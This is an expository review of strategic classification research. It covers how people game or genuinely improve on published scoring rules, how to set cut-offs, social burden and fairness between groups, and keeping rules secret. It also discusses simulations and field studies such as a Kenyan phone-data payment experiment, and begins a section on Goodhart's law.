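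4. Calculate a loss that penalises rejection in proportion to q and acceptance in proportion to 1 − q.
5. Adjust the weights and cut-off to reduce the average loss, allowing for the effect of the adjustment on q, and set any negative weight to zero.
6. Repeat, and keep the version with the lowest loss on separate validation data.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the improvement error of the resulting rule is at most

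L + c(1 + C)·√(D/n) + (1 + C)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + 4C·e_η.

Here L is the average training loss, n is the number of training examples, c is a constant and D is a complexity measure whose value is below 12(d + 1). C is an upper bound on how far anyone's score can be from the cut-off after allowing for movement, and e_η is the largest error in the estimate of η at any point people can reach.

The two middle terms vanish as n grows, but the last one shrinks only if the estimate of η improves. If g is known and the features vary in every direction, e_η falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of examples used to estimate η. The bound is more useful for showing which errors matter than for certifying a particular classifier. For example, with C = 5 and an estimate of η that is always within 2 percentage points, the last term alone is 0.4.

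### Where the best cut-off lies

Suppose the probability of being qualified in the hiring test rises along a logistic curve, from 27 per cent at a score of 0.575 to 50 per cent at 0.60, 73 per cent at 0.625 and 88 per cent at 0.65. Scores are still uniformly distributed and candidates can move by 0.05. The table shows the percentage of candidates misclassified at the best cut-off for each kind of error.

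| Published cut-off | Best for | Standard error | Gaming error | Improvement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | Standard | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.642 | Improvement | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.650 | Gaming | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The best cut-off for improvement is above 0.60 because candidates who stop at 0.60 have only an even chance of being qualified. A slightly higher cut-off leads them to improve further and turns away only people who start near 0.55, few of whom are qualified.

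Shrivastava and colleagues state this order for any single score, but it doesn't always hold. The best cut-off for improvement can't be below the standard one, but it can be above the one for gaming. They miss this because their printed proof reverses an inequality. Suppose 99 per cent of candidates score between 0.61 and 0.63, and the rest are spread evenly over the whole scale. The best cut-off against gaming is still 0.65. If the employer raises the cut-off to 0.66, it loses only the candidates between 0.60 and 0.61, who are 0.01 per cent of the total. Everyone in the large group climbs to 0.66 instead of 0.65, and their probability of being qualified is 92 per cent instead of 88, so the best cut-off for improvement is higher than 0.65.

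They also prove a weaker result that doesn't have this problem and holds for any number of features. Under their assumptions, the best linear rule against gaming never has a higher improvement error than the best standard rule. They therefore recommend the rule against gaming when η is too hard to estimate. In the table, following this advice reduces the improvement error from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent, close to the minimum.

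### Will the old relation still hold?

All these calculations assume that people who move to a score of 0.65 are as likely to be qualified as people who scored 0.65 before the rule existed. The applicant who can either study or buy coaching shows why this may be wrong. Before the employer used the test, hardly anyone had a reason to buy coaching, so a high score usually meant that someone had studied. Afterwards, many people may reach 0.65 through coaching. On that assumption, 88 per cent of those who move to 0.65 are qualified. If they all bought coaching, the true figure is the average qualification rate at their original scores, about 72 per cent.

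More data from before the rule won't reveal the mistake, because those data can't distinguish the effect of a higher score from the effect of whatever used to produce it. Miller and colleagues identified the same difficulty. Shrivastava and colleagues don't need to label each feature as causal or not, but they need the relation in the old data to be causal.

They accept that data from before deployment can't test this assumption. They reply that accepting the single-index model everywhere is enough to predict outcomes at new positions without another untestable assumption. The only unknowns are the weights, which can be estimated from the old data if the features vary enough. They consider the assumption most reasonable when features represent skills or substantive credentials rather than mere signals, and they leave causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work.

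This addresses a statistical worry about extrapolation but not the causal objection, because the model could fit every past applicant perfectly and still be wrong about people who respond to the rule.

Their checks have the same limitation. In four real data sets, they fitted logistic regressions to features they had selected and, where necessary, reversed so that higher values were favourable. All the weights were positive, and the predictions mostly matched the observed rates. In the two income data sets, where age was one of the three features, the models overestimated the chance of a high income for people over 60 and for those working more than 60 hours a week. A positive weight on age shows that older people in the data tend to earn more, but it doesn't show what happens when someone changes a feature to satisfy a classifier.

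On artificial data with a known η, the estimated probabilities of improvement were off by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. But the simulation keeps the relation the same after people move by design. Shrivastava and colleagues say that the improvement rates in their experiments are not an independent test of this assumption.

A real test needs outcomes from people who have responded to a published rule, as in Shavit and colleagues' trials. In the hiring example, the employer could publish its cut-off of 0.65 and follow up the people it hires with scores at or just above it, most of whom will have moved there. With 200 such people, the share who are qualified would typically vary by about 3 percentage points by chance, which is small compared with the gap between 72 and 88 per cent. A result near 80 per cent would suggest that about half of them had really improved.

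## Costs that the error rate leaves out

Suppose the employer in the hiring test publishes a cut-off of 0.65, and every candidate can raise their score by up to 0.05 through real improvement. The improvement error is then zero. But the 5 per cent of candidates who start between 0.60 and 0.65 can already do the job, and they still have to raise their scores to get it. Another 5 per cent start between 0.55 and 0.60. They could have become qualified by improving to 0.60, but they have no reason to try because 0.65 is out of their reach.

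Attias and colleagues state that neither outcome counts as an error in their model. Ashkezari and Ben-David call the first outcome an unnecessary burden on agents, and leave open how far a learner can reduce that burden while keeping its error low.

### Missed chances to improve

For the second outcome, Attias and colleagues define a separate loss. It is the share of agents for whom three things are true:

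- the agent starts at a truly negative point;
- at least one point in its movement set is truly positive;
- the published classifier accepts no point in its movement set.

(Their printed formula has an equals sign where their proofs need an inequality.)

In the hiring test, this loss is t − 0.60 for any cut-off t between 0.60 and 0.65. Below 0.60 it is zero, but the improvement error is above 5 per cent. Both are therefore zero only at exactly 0.60, which a learner with a finite sample will almost surely miss. If the employer publishes the lowest passing score among 59 examples as the cut-off, the error is zero with 95 per cent confidence, but on average 1.6 per cent of candidates lose their chance to qualify. With 590 examples, the average falls to 0.17 per cent, so more data can still help candidates after the employer's error has reached zero.

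In the graph model, a finite sample can bring both losses to zero. The learner again accepts exactly the nodes it has seen to be positive. Suppose each truly positive node has at least k truly positive neighbours, and each truly negative node that has any truly positive neighbours has at least j. The sample now has to include a positive neighbour of each of those negative nodes as well. By the same argument as for the error alone, both losses are zero with probability at least 1−δ once the number of draws reaches

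n·(ln n + ln(1/δ)) / min(k + 1, j).

Attias and colleagues give a slightly looser version, with k in place of k + 1. In the earlier example with 1,000 nodes and k = 49, about 200 labels were enough for zero error. The same 200 labels also prevent missed chances if j is at least 50, but if j is 10, the learner needs about 990 labels.

Choosing the examples carefully can make this problem worse. If a teacher shows only a smallest dominating set of the positive nodes, the student still has zero error, but the teacher may have left out every positive neighbour of a truly negative node. Agents at that node could have qualified by moving to one of those neighbours, but the student accepts none of the nodes they can reach.

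### What qualified people pay

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the cost to qualified people. Their social burden is the average, over truly positive agents, of the lowest cost of reaching an accepted point:

E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with h(x′) = 1 | the agent is truly positive ].

Agents whom the classifier already accepts add zero to the measure. It includes the cost of gaining acceptance even for agents who wouldn't find it worthwhile, so it doesn't depend on predicting which agents will change their features.

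Suppose that acceptance in the hiring test is worth 1 and that each 0.01 added to a score costs 0.2, so everyone has a reach of 0.05. The table gives errors and missed chances as percentages of all candidates.

| Published cut-off | Gaming error | Improvement error | Missed chances | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.06 |
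| 0.70 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |

Milli and colleagues, who study only gaming, prove that the trade-off in the first three rows holds in general. They assume that moving to a position where people are more likely to be qualified always costs something, and that any other move is free. As with separable costs, every classifier then has the same effect as a cut-off, here on the probability of being qualified. Raising the cut-off never lowers anyone's cost of reaching it. Accuracy rises with the cut-off up to the highest level that someone with an even chance of being qualified can reach, then falls.

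Any rule that is more accurate against gaming than the best ordinary rule therefore also imposes a higher burden. The paper's abstract says this of any increase in accuracy, which is too strong, because lowering the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.65 raises accuracy and reduces the burden. Between 0.60 and 0.65, however, the employer has to choose between higher accuracy and a lower burden, and the standard solution to the Stackelberg game is 0.65, where the burden is highest in that range.

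Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice is often in between. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid may be the least able to change their features, but aid that goes to people who game the rule is no longer available to those who need it most. An institution can also raise its cut-off gradually if people take time to learn how to game the rule.

They add that a burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the same rule leads unqualified people to improve. In the hiring test that doesn't happen, because each step from 0.60 to 0.65 increases the burden and puts the job out of reach for more people who could have qualified.

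### Credit scores

A rule can also burden one group more than another, a difference Milli and colleagues call the social gap. They examined it using 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100. A borrower counted as having defaulted if they were at least 90 days late on a debt within the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders typically require a score of 58 for their best rates.

Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Milli and colleagues assumed that raising a score costs everyone the same amount α per point, and calculated the difference between these two groups' average cost of reaching each cut-off from 0 to 100. The difference grew as the cut-off rose, for every α they tried.

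The gap grows because raising the cut-off by one point costs α for each borrower who was already below it. If 50 per cent of one group's good borrowers are below the cut-off and 30 per cent of the other's, the next point adds 0.2α to the gap. The data establish that the score distributions differ in this way, but the growing gap follows from the assumed cost. Nobody in the study changed a score, so the study can't show what raising one really costs.

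In a second calculation, each point also cost Black borrowers more, which Milli and colleagues consider plausible because lower average wages make it harder to pay off debt. The gap then grew faster. Unequal costs create a gap even if both groups have the same scores. If every move costs one group κ times as much as the other, the gap is κ − 1 times the burden on the group with lower costs.

### The same cut-off for two groups

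Suppose two groups take the hiring test, with identical scores and the same true cut-off of 0.60. Raising a score is two and a half times as hard for group B as for group A, perhaps because group B's members have less free time. Members of group A can therefore raise their scores by 0.05, and members of group B by only 0.02. The table shows the percentage of each group that the employer misclassifies.

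| Published cut-off | Gaming, A | Gaming, B | Improvement, A | Improvement, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When moves are real, a cut-off of 0.65 has zero error for group A but rejects the 3 per cent of group B who start between 0.60 and 0.63, who are qualified but can't reach it. Any cut-off from 0.60 to 0.62 has zero error for both groups. Finding one takes 149 examples, instead of the 59 needed for group A alone, because group B can't move as far. Using only 59, which would be enough if everyone could move by 0.05, leaves a 30 per cent chance of rejecting some qualified members of group B.

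Even at 0.62, where the error is zero for everyone, the burden is 0.025 on group B and 0.01 on group A. Among unqualified candidates who could have qualified, three fifths of those in group A still have a target within reach, compared with none in group B.

If moves are gaming, no single cut-off is perfect for both groups. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) proved that the resulting errors favour the advantaged group. They assume that every move costs the disadvantaged group at least as much as the advantaged one, and that the learner must use the same rule for both. The learner knows all the costs and true cut-offs, so the errors don't come from a lack of data. Its best cut-off always lies between the one that is perfect for the disadvantaged group and the higher one that is perfect for the advantaged group. In that range, everyone wrongly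 accepted belongs to the advantaged group and everyone wrongly rejected to the disadvantaged group. With linear costs, the same is true for any number of features.

### When a subsidy hurts the people who receive it

An obvious remedy is to pay part of the disadvantaged group's costs. Hu and colleagues show that this can leave both groups worse off. In their example, the groups are equally large and each has scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The true cut-off is 0.4 for group A and 0.3 for group B, and moving from x to y costs

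- (8√y + y) − (8√x + x) in group A;
- 12√y − 12√x in group B.

Without a subsidy, the learner's best cut-off is 0.398. This cut-off classifies group B perfectly but lets in members of group A who start between 0.272 and 0.4, who make up 6.4 per cent of all candidates.

If the learner can subsidise group B and wants to minimise its error rate plus three quarters of its spending per candidate, its best plan is to pay 44 per cent of group B's costs and raise the cut-off to 0.546. This plan classifies everyone in group A correctly and misclassifies only the members of group B who start between 0.3 and 0.348. The error rate falls to 2.4 per cent.

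No candidate gains from the subsidy once the cut-off rises. Some qualified members of group B lose their places, and those who still have to move pay more than before, because the higher cut-off costs them more than the subsidy saves. A member of group B who starts at 0.35 used to pay 0.47 and now pays 0.99 for an acceptance worth 1. In group A, qualified members who have to move also pay more, and unqualified members can no longer get in.

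Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist and give further examples with linear costs, but they don't claim that these cases are typical. The harm comes from the higher cut-off. If the learner had left it at 0.398, the subsidy would have made group B better off. Hu and colleagues also show that in some cases the learner and both groups would all be better off if nobody could change their features.

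### Agents who have to guess the rule

An institution might keep its rule secret to prevent moves. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if people then try to work the rule out. Each person sees a sample of other people's features and the decisions they received, fits a classifier to them, and responds as if this estimate were exact. The institution has corrected its rule for gaming, but it assumes that people respond to the real rule. The price of opacity is the institution's error under these conditions minus its error if it had published the rule.

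Small mistakes by the agents about the cut-off can raise the error rate substantially. Suppose candidates in the hiring test are gaming with a reach of 0.05, and the employer secretly sets the cut-off at 0.65, which would give zero error if it were public. If candidates believe the cut-off is 0.64, nobody moves beyond 0.64, so the employer rejects everyone who started between 0.60 and 0.65, and its error rises to 5 per cent. If they believe it is 0.66, the employer rejects only the qualified candidates who started between 0.60 and 0.61, because they think the job is out of reach and stay where they are. The error is then 1 per cent.

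Ghalme and colleagues proved that when a firm keeps its rule secret, the only people whose outcomes change are those it would have accepted under a public rule and now rejects. Let p be their share of the population and e the error rate of the public rule. The public rule wrongly accepted the unqualified people in this group, so they make up at most e of the population. Secrecy therefore corrects at most e and adds at least p − e in new errors, so it raises the error rate whenever p is more than 2e.

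In a simulation using 20,222 loan applications to the lending site Prosper and Hardt and colleagues' algorithm, keeping the rule secret lowered the firm's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant saw only a few decisions. Accuracy was still about 4 points lower when each saw 4,096. When applicants saw only a few decisions, the secret rule rejected about half of the deserving applicants whom a public rule would have approved.

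Prosper also has a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could model applicants who learn from the people they know. One applicant would have got a loan with her true features. But the site had turned down all but one of her contacts, so she badly misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan. Keeping the rule secret therefore favours well-connected applicants. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which unequal access to past decisions leads to unfair outcomes between groups.

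The experiment used real applications but simulated the responses, and its labels came from the site's own risk scores instead of repayment. The result also depends on agents trusting their estimates completely. An applicant who knew that 0.64 was only an estimate might aim for 0.66 to be safe.

### Agents who know only past rules

Shao and colleagues consider a different kind of secrecy. Agents arrive one at a time and know every past rule but not the current one, like applicants to a university that publishes last year's admission cut-offs. They respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it. The learner is deterministic, and some rule in its class would make no errors if it had been used from the start.

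The worst-case number of mistakes can then be about 1/(1−γ) times as large as under a public rule, because agents keep responding to rules that the learner has abandoned. Suppose the learner has long accepted one certificate and then switches to another. The next seven applicants still get the old certificate if γ = 0.9, and the next 69 do if γ = 0.99.

Keeping the rule secret also leaves the learner with less information. Under a public rule, rejected agents haven't moved, so the learner sees their true features. Agents who rely on an outdated rule may move and still be rejected, and the learner can't tell where they started. This can multiply the number of mistakes by the largest number of starting points from which agents can reach any single position.

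Both factors are worst-case figures, and they arise because the learner changes the rule. If the learner started with the perfect rule and kept it, agents would soon know it and secrecy would make no difference.

### Publish or conceal

The argument for secrecy is strongest when people can't learn enough about the rule to act on it. They then leave their features unchanged, so an ordinary classifier works as intended and qualified people bear no extra burden. People who could game the rule more easily than others also lose that advantage.

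Partial secrecy can help too, especially if the employer hasn't corrected its rule for gaming. Suppose the cut-off is 0.60 but candidates believe it is 0.59. Unqualified candidates move up to 0.59 and fail, so the employer makes no mistakes, whereas a public cut-off of 0.60 would have a gaming error of 5 per cent. Ghalme and colleagues confirm that the price of opacity can be negative.

However, a rule is hard to keep secret. Hardt and colleagues warned that rules leak and that outsiders can infer them from decisions. In Germany, a public campaign collected people's data to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. A firm that expects people to respond to its rule also needs to know what they believe the rule is. Ghalme and colleagues show that the usual learning guarantees hold again if the firm can predict those beliefs. The simplest way to know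 them, though, is to publish the rule.

Shao and colleagues mention proposals for intermediate policies, such as releasing a set of possible rules that includes the real one, or telling rejected people what change would have led to acceptance.

Publishing the cutoff matters most when moves are real, because people need to know what to aim for. Suppose the employer sets the cutoff at 0.62, which would give zero improvement error if it were public, but candidates believe it is 0.61. Those who start between 0.56 and 0.61 move to 0.61 and become able to do the job, but the employer rejects them all. It also rejects the qualified candidates between 0.61 and 0.62, who don't move because they think they already pass. The error rises from zero to 6 per cent.

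## Evidence from data sets, user studies and the field

Most of the results so far show what happens if people respond to a classifier as a model assumes. There is much less evidence on how they actually respond. Many experiments use real data but compute people's responses with a program, so they can test a learning method but not the assumed behaviour. Only a few studies observe people, either in experiments that pay them according to a rule or in cases where a real benefit depends on a score.

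### Simulated improvement on real data

Attias and colleagues used simulations to test their advice that a learner should be cautious when people can improve. They took three real data sets: Adult (US census records, with income as the label), OULAD (students at the Open University) and a collection of law school records. They added an artificial data set with eight features and two well-separated classes. The experiment had five steps:

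1. Fit a decision tree to the whole data set until it makes no mistakes, and treat it as the true rule f*.
2. Train a two-layer neural network on 70 per cent of the data and keep the rest for testing.
3. For each test agent the network rejects, search for a change that would get the agent accepted. The search follows the network's gradient, adjusts only features that people could improve, and changes none of them by more than a budget r.
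4. Check the new position against the tree. If the tree also accepts it, the agent has improved. If not, the agent is a false positive.
5. Measure the network's error again.

They compared a standard network, which weights false positives and false negatives equally, with cautious networks trained to give false positives more weight. They show the errors after movement only as curves, so the last column of the table describes them in words.

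| Data set | Standard network's error before moves (%) | Cautious networks' error as r grows |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.9 | Falls close to zero |
| OULAD | 32.2 | Falls, although false positives increase at first |
| Law school | 9.9 | Falls close to zero |
| Artificial | 0.6 | Reaches zero |

The cautious networks started with higher errors than the standard one because they rejected more qualified agents. Their errors fell quickly as the budget rose to 2, but only slightly beyond that. The standard network's error fell slowly because some agents improved while others moved to points that it wrongly accepted.

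Putting extra weight on false positives worked better than accepting only agents whom the network gave a probability above 0.9. The extra weight worked best where it removed nearly all false positives before anyone moved. Almost every wrongly rejected agent could then reach a point that was truly positive. On OULAD, some false positives remained, and more agents became false positives as the budget grew.

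The paper's captions seem to swap the two weights. A caption for Adult gives false positives a weight of 0.001 and false negatives 4.4, but according to the appendix, false positives counted 4,400 times as much as false negatives. The captions for OULAD and the artificial data list the weights in the same order. If these are also swapped, false positives counted about 111 times as much as false negatives on the artificial data but only 1.5 times as much on OULAD, which may be why so many false positives remained there.

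The main weakness of the experiment is the decision tree. It fits every record perfectly, but Attias and colleagues found that such models often overfit. Agents who move usually land between the records, where the tree's labels are least reliable. Attias and colleagues repeated the test with other models that fit the data almost perfectly, including random forests, and the error fell in much the same way. But all these models learned from the same correlations, so if people who work long hours earn more partly for other reasons, every model will exaggerate how much working longer would raise someone's income.

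The simulation also tests the learner less strictly than the theory's worst-case convention does, because it checks only the one accepted point that the search finds.

### The same data with a different model of improvement

Shrivastava and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Adult, a law school data set, HELOC (applications for home-equity credit), ACS Income (a newer alternative to Adult) and an artificial data set. They used 45 per cent of each data set to estimate the probability that a person with given features is qualified, another 45 per cent for training, and 5 per cent each for validation and testing. A program then moved each agent to its best response and drew a new label at random, using the estimated probability at the new position.

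They compared four learners: an ordinary support vector machine, Levanon and Rosenfeld's method for gaming, their own method for improvement, and the cautious approach of Attias and colleagues. In the table, the first number is the improvement error in per cent. The number in brackets is the percentage of agents who moved and became qualified, calculated from the published counts.

| Data set | Ordinary | For gaming | For improvement | Cautious |
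|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 62.4 (13) | 15.5 (65) | 15.8 (71) | 17.9 (40) |
| HELOC | 38.9 (25) | 32.5 (39) | 22.0 (51) | 25.7 (38) |
| Law school | 5.3 (50) | 30.1 (69) | 4.7 (59) | 5.5 (52) |
| ACS Income | 40.6 (33) | 19.5 (91) | 6.4 (88) | 36.1 (63) |
| Artificial | 36.6 (36) | 21.1 (92) | 6.3 (87) | 8.1 (81) |

The method for improvement had the lowest error on every data set except Adult, where the method for gaming was slightly better. On most data sets, it also led many more people to improve than the method for gaming did. On ACS Income, 2,310 people became qualified under it, compared with 725 under the method for gaming. The percentages in brackets don't show this difference, because the method for gaming gave few people a reason to move, and most of those who did move improved.

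The law school result is a reason for caution about the advice to use a rule against gaming when the effects of improvement are too hard to estimate. On this data set, the method that guards against gaming had an error of 30.1 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent for the ordinary method. Both methods used data reweighted to compensate for very unequal class sizes. The result doesn't contradict the theorem behind the advice, which compares the best possible rules. But a learner who follows the advice gets a trained rule, and the theorem doesn't guarantee how well that rule will do.

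The cautious approach brought the error on Adult close to zero in its inventors' simulation but left it at 17.9 per cent in this one. The two experiments differ in their features, costs and classifiers, and above all in what happens to people who move. The first uses a fixed tree to decide whether a person has improved, so zero error is possible, while the second decides this partly at random, so even the best rule makes mistakes. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is mismatched. It also favours their method, which trains on the same kind of relation that generates the new labels. The simulations can therefore rank learning methods only under a given assumption about improvement, and the ranking may change with that assumption.

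### Retraining when people keep responding

Institutions often respond to gaming by retraining their rule on newer data. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a case where this fails. A policymaker pays each person an amount predicted from three kinds of behaviour, and the error is the squared difference between this payment and the right one. The first behaviour predicts the right payment best but is also the easiest to change. Changing any behaviour is ten times as hard for a random half of the population as for the other half.

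| Rule | Error on its training data | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Retrained 1,001 times | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Rule that anticipates the response | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Ordinary regression gives the first behaviour a weight of about 3. People who can easily change it raise it by about 30 units, so they receive about 90 more than they should. In the new data, this behaviour mostly shows who is good at gaming. The retrained rule therefore leaves it out and uses the other two, which people then change instead. The first behaviour returns to its natural level and looks informative again, so the next rule uses it again.

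Each retrained rule looks accurate on the data used to train it, so the policymaker gets no warning. The last rule in the table does worse than the others in training but far better in use, because it gives little weight to anything people can easily change. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to show how much harm gaming can do, and they note that retraining does converge in some other cases.

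### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues then tested their approach on people. They say their experiment was the first, to their knowledge, to deploy rules of this kind where people had a real reason to game them. It imitated digital credit, in which an app decides how much to lend people from how they use their phones. In 2018, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to a prediction instead.

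They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Each week, the app gave every participant one of three randomly assigned tasks:

- **No task.** The payment didn't depend on phone use, so these weeks showed people's natural behaviour.
- **A simple task.** The payment depended on one behaviour. For example, a participant might earn 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.
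- **A complex task.** The payment depended on what kind of person the app predicted the participant to be. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant had a high income.

The first two kinds of week provided the training data. In the complex tasks, the researchers randomly varied whether the payment came from a standard rule or one that accounted for gaming, and whether participants could see the rule. Those who could see it also got a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

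Sending fewer texts for a week doesn't change a person's income or intelligence. All the responses to the complex tasks were therefore gaming, so the experiment provides no evidence about improvement.

### Whether people respond as the models assume

The researchers modelled the cost of changing a behaviour by an amount z as cz²/2, where c depends on the behaviour. A person paid β per unit of change does best to change the behaviour by β/c. The table shows the model's predictions for a payment of 1 cent per unit, using the estimated costs for a participant with ordinary technical skills.

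| Behaviour | Estimated c | Predicted change per week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People changed the behaviour they were paid for roughly in proportion to the payment, which matches the model's assumption. They responded less to penalties than to rewards. Most payments had no clear effect on other behaviours, with a few exceptions. For example, people paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring.

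People differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described themselves as good with technology found it 9 per cent easier on average. When unexplained differences are included, someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Raising a cut-off therefore can't correct exactly for everyone's gaming.

Participants who couldn't see the rule were poor at guessing it. Only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in rewarded behaviours were in the direction that paid more, compared with 75.4 per cent when participants could see the rule. Most of the estimates were imprecise, and even with the rule visible, only 16.7 per cent were both in the right direction and statistically significant. Still, the difference supports the theory's usual assumption that people can act on a published rule, and it shows how much their response depends on seeing it.

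The experiment doesn't test the sharpest prediction of the accept-or-reject models, that only people just below a cut-off will change. Payments rose smoothly with the predicted value, up to a maximum, so most participants had some reason to change.

### Rules that allow for gaming

The standard method in the experiment was LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only a few features. The alternative used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond to each possible rule, then chose the rule that would be most accurate after they responded. The table shows how each rule set the payment for a high income.

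| | Standard rule | Rule allowing for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Starting payment (shillings) | 301 | 305 |
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The second rule cuts the weight on texts sent to about a quarter of what it was, because texts are so easy to change, but hardly reduces the weight on calls. Some people can change their texts far more than others, so after they respond, the number of texts partly measures skill at gaming. If everyone could change their texts by the same amount, the learner could keep the original weight and subtract a constant from every payment.

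Allowing for gaming adds little error if nobody games. On data from weeks without a task, the typical error in the income payments was $3.58 under the rule that allowed for gaming and $3.57 under the standard rule. If people could see the rule, the model predicted errors of $3.59 with the allowance and $3.70 without it. The predicted benefit was much larger for some of the other characteristics. Over all the complex tasks, the model predicted an error of $4.02 with the allowance and $7.78 without it.

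When the researchers put the rules into use, those that allowed for gaming were more accurate on average. Showing people the rule reduced performance by 23 per cent for the standard rules (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and by 9.3 per cent for those that allowed for gaming (standard error 4.2 points). An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put the smaller loss at about 8 per cent.

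So secrecy made both kinds of rule more accurate here, whereas it made the lender less accurate in Ghalme and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants. This is probably because the simulated applicants acted on a rule they had inferred from the decisions other people received. The Kenyan participants had no such examples, and they never got a secret version of a task after seeing its rule.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about real lending:

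- **The predictions were weak.** Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, so the rules weren't accurate even before anyone gamed them.
- **Some participants dropped out in some weeks.** The analysis leaves out weeks in which a person didn't accept the task or upload data. Participants had to accept before seeing the task, which makes it less likely that those who accepted differed between rules.
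- **The rules weren't quite the intended ones.** The researchers used preliminary cost estimates, and until January 2020 a calculation contained an error. They estimate that the median rule still achieved 90 per cent of the possible benefit.
- **The stakes were modest.** The payments were similar in size to a typical digital loan in Kenya, about 5 dollars, and each task lasted less than a week. People might learn to game a permanent rule more thoroughly.

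A lender may not want to pay customers for weeks to measure these costs. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) tries a cheaper method, asking people hypothetically how they would respond. The answers greatly understated how much the cost of changing differs between behaviours. In the experiment, calls made were 14 times as costly to change as texts sent, but the survey implied a ratio of 1.4. Even so, the model predicts that an income rule built from the survey answers would achieve about four fifths of the benefit of one built from the measured costs, though an intelligence rule built from them would achieve none.

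### When a score decides a real benefit

Evidence from real decisions shows that people game scores when the benefit matters to them, but it rarely shows how they weighed the costs. Björkegren and colleagues cite Camacho and Conover's 2011 study of Colombia, where a rule based on household characteristics decided who could join social programmes. After local officials learned the rule, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of people hiding or moving assets and families borrowing and lending children.

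This was gaming, since a family that hides assets is no poorer than before. In the models, the people being classified learn the rule, but here officials learned it. If officials help with a household's answers, or change them, the household's own costs are a poor guide to how far its score can move.

People may also respond to a rule that they have only guessed. A 2018 study by Banerjee and colleagues, which Björkegren and colleagues also cite, examined a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. People could guess from the question, without seeing a formula, that owning one might count against them. In a follow-up survey, they under-reported owning a flat-screen television by 16 per cent to seem less wealthy. This too was gaming, because they changed their answers and not their wealth.

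Digital lenders keep their formulas secret, but that hasn't always protected them. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied one lender's decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate test data. He worked out the algorithm, took 30,000 dollars in a day and disappeared. This case fits the early Stackelberg models of spam well, but most borrowers lack the time and the SIM cards to do the same.

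Gaming is easier to document than improvement. Researchers can detect gaming by comparing a household's answers with what it owns, but to detect improvement they have to follow people long enough to see whether their outcomes change. Some responses are therefore hard to classify. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named the hope of a larger digital loan as one of their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. Building up savings for this reason may make someone a safer borrower, but moving money into the account just before applying and taking it out afterwards does not. The survey can't distinguish the two, and the lender would see the same balance on the day of the application. To tell them apart, the lender would need to know whether the savings stayed in the account and whether these borrowers repaid more often than others who had started with similar balances.

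## Goodhart's law and misspecified objectives in deployed systems

Gaming a classifier is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, he wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

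Goodhart described a tendency, and the popular form of his law, which allows no exceptions, is too strong. In the hiring test, for example, a published cut-off of 0.65 is a target for everyone just below it, yet it classifies every candidate correctly whether they game the test or improve.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy (a measurable stand-in for a goal) can break its link with the goal. Suppose a college wants able students and admits them by test score. Applicants' ability averages 500, with a standard deviation of 100.

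The regressional variant of Goodhart's law requires only noise in the measure. If the score is ability plus random noise with a standard deviation of 50, an applicant who scores 800 has an expected ability of 740, because very high scores are partly luck. This occurs with every inexact measure, but higher scorers still have higher ability on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction.

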